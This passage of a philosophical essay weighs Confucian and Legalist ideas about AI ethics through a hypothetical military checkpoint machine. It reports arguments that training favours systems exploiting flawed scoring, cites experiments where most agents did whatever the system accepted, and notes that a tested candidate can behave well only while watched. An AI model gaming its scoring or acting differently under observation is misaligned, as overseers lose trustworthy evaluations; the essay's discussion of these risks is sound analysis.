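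Wentworth argues that virtue would not be enough even if every candidate had it. People have different habits, and the company will promote too many candidates who happen to do what a flawed test rewards, even if they don't mean to exploit it. Training likewise keeps whichever versions of an AI system score best. Developers worry that a system might come to pursue aims of its own and deliberately exploit flaws in the scoring. Wentworth argues that even if they excluded such systems, the same flaws would still favour others that behaved just as badly by accident. He concludes that developers have to fix the scoring.

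A commenter replied that telling people to make the right rules is like telling programmers to write correct software. Telling people to have the right values is no worse, the commenter argued, so the argument against the Confucians works equally well against the Legalists. Wentworth strongly agreed and called this the main weakness of the post. He kept the narrower claim that bad behaviour which scores well is a problem whether or not anything intends it.

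That claim survives the objection. A developer who looks only for bad intentions will miss harmful accidents, just as Han Fei's ruler could be ruined by honest incompetence. The two remedies are equally difficult, but they aren't interchangeable. Another commenter pointed out that an overseer who relies on rules has to stay ahead of the system, whereas a system with sound principles might behave well in situations nobody foresaw. He wrote that the hope in Confucianism is that "everyone can be their own overseer". He also wanted to keep tests and restrictions in case the principles turned out to be wrong.

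The Confucian side also has a problem with selection. One participant in the discussion complained that "be virtuous" doesn't tell the company how to choose anybody. Another noted that if candidates know they are being tested, a ruthless leader can act nicely for a day and look the same as a benevolent one. Vaid's experiments give each side some support, since most agents did whatever the system accepted but one model stayed honest.

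In the checkpoint case, Wentworth's advice would mean checking the scoring for flaws before suspecting the machine of malice. If developers scored the machine only on how many armed cars it stopped, training would favour stopping every car, which would cause queues that nobody intended. The commenter's approach would add training on principles, such as treating drivers as people with somewhere to go.

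### Collecting less and deciding locally

The philosopher Yingjin Xu thinks that Confucian government should collect less information, whereas the proposals so far try to make a machine behave well with whatever information it has. In the Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*, Xu contrasts a Zhou style of government, which left local communities alone, with a Qin style that standardised everything from writing to the width of chariot axles so that the state could see and use its people's resources.

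Xu's main example of the Zhou style is the well-field system, which Mencius admired. A square of land was divided like a noughts-and-crosses grid. Eight families each farmed an outer plot for themselves, and together they farmed the middle plot, whose harvest went to the lord as tax. The lord therefore never had to measure what any family grew. Because the plots were side by side, a bad year would usually affect all of them, so the tax fell when the families' own harvests did. Historians disagree about how far the system existed as Mencius describes it, but the idea doesn't depend on that.

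The other example is the eleventh-century lending scheme that its makers called a *fa*. Confucian critics said it turned officials from the people's teachers into their moneylenders. Xu adds that to run the scheme, the state had to find out who needed a loan. Xu takes the critics to imply that a good official resists the urge to gather such data, even when it might help people.

Today, Xu argues, technology companies gather data in the Qin style, and laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation only slow them down. When Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon $886.6 million in 2021, the company disputed the fine, suggesting a long legal fight ahead. Xu would prefer household robots that learn from one home, keep its data there and serve the family. They would help local families resist large powers, as the droids in *Star Wars* help a few rebels against an empire.

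Parts of this argument are doubtful. The most capable AI systems still learn from enormous amounts of data, and Xu accepts that the alternative isn't ready. But a developer can train a model on data from elsewhere and run it on a machine that sends no data out, which would address much of Xu's concern. Strengthening powerful families is a bigger worry, since loyal robots would have made it even easier for the three great families of Lu to push aside their duke.

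Xu doesn't discuss checkpoints, but the argument implies running them very differently. An army in the Qin style would photograph every driver, link the pictures to a register of the whole valley, and apply one rule at every bridge. Under Xu's approach, the machine would look for weapons and keep no names, and someone in the valley could decide to keep the bridge open late during the harvest or for a funeral. The drawback for the army is that a machine that keeps no record of drivers can't recognise a man who planted a bomb the week before. The farmer's family would also need some record of what happened on the bridge. The machine could store one locally for a short time, under the control of someone other than the officer it might embarrass.

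### Courtesy, character and the people in charge

All of these proposals share the problem that a machine can perform ritual without feeling anything. Confucius couldn't bear ritual without reverence, and said that a son who feeds his parents without respecting them does no more than people do for dogs and horses (*Analects* 2.7). Liu concedes that robots lack the moral feelings that Mencius thought everyone was born with, but argues that they can still be moral agents in a functional sense. That may be good enough for many purposes. For example, a driver would probably prefer a polite recording to a soldier who swears at him.

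A guard and a driver who meet every morning may each learn to treat the other a little better, as when the guard finds out that the man in the blue van is the baker. A machine could recognise the van, but the guard it replaced would lose the habit of courtesy. Zhu and colleagues could answer that ritual is valuable for its effect on the people who take part, so a robot that prompted them to be courteous would be useful even though it felt nothing. They cite the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's example of a setting that makes Amazon's voice assistant respond only to polite requests. At an armed barrier, though, people are polite because they are afraid, and *Analects* 2.3 warns that fear doesn't teach people shame.

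Virtue is also hard to verify. Confucius learned this from his pupil Zai Yu, whom he caught sleeping in the daytime. He said he used to trust people to do what they said, but now he watched what they did as well (5.10). This is a little like Han Fei's approach, but Confucius also wanted to know a man's motives and what he was content with (2.10), which takes years of acquaintance.

An army can observe a machine more closely than Confucius could observe a pupil, because it can record every decision and replay the same situation many times. But it still can't be sure that the machine will behave as well in a new situation, and it has to repeat some of this observation after each update.

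A Confucian may look for virtue most in the people who deploy the machine. When Ji Kangzi asked about thieves, Confucius turned to Ji Kangzi's own greed. A courteous, patient and truthful machine on the bridge would not make the occupation just, and it might make an unjust occupation easier to sustain, because fewer soldiers would have to see what the occupation did to the valley. Liu tries to address this within the machine, with a rule against helping with evil projects. But the deploying army defines the machine's role and can choose a supplier whose machines have no such rule.

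The people of the valley can judge the army more easily than they can judge the software. They can see whether the army asks them about the opening hours, whether anyone comes when the machine hurts somebody, and whether the rule changes afterwards. Mencius advised King Xuan to consult the people of Yan and then withdraw his army. Improving the machine on the bridge is no substitute for either step.
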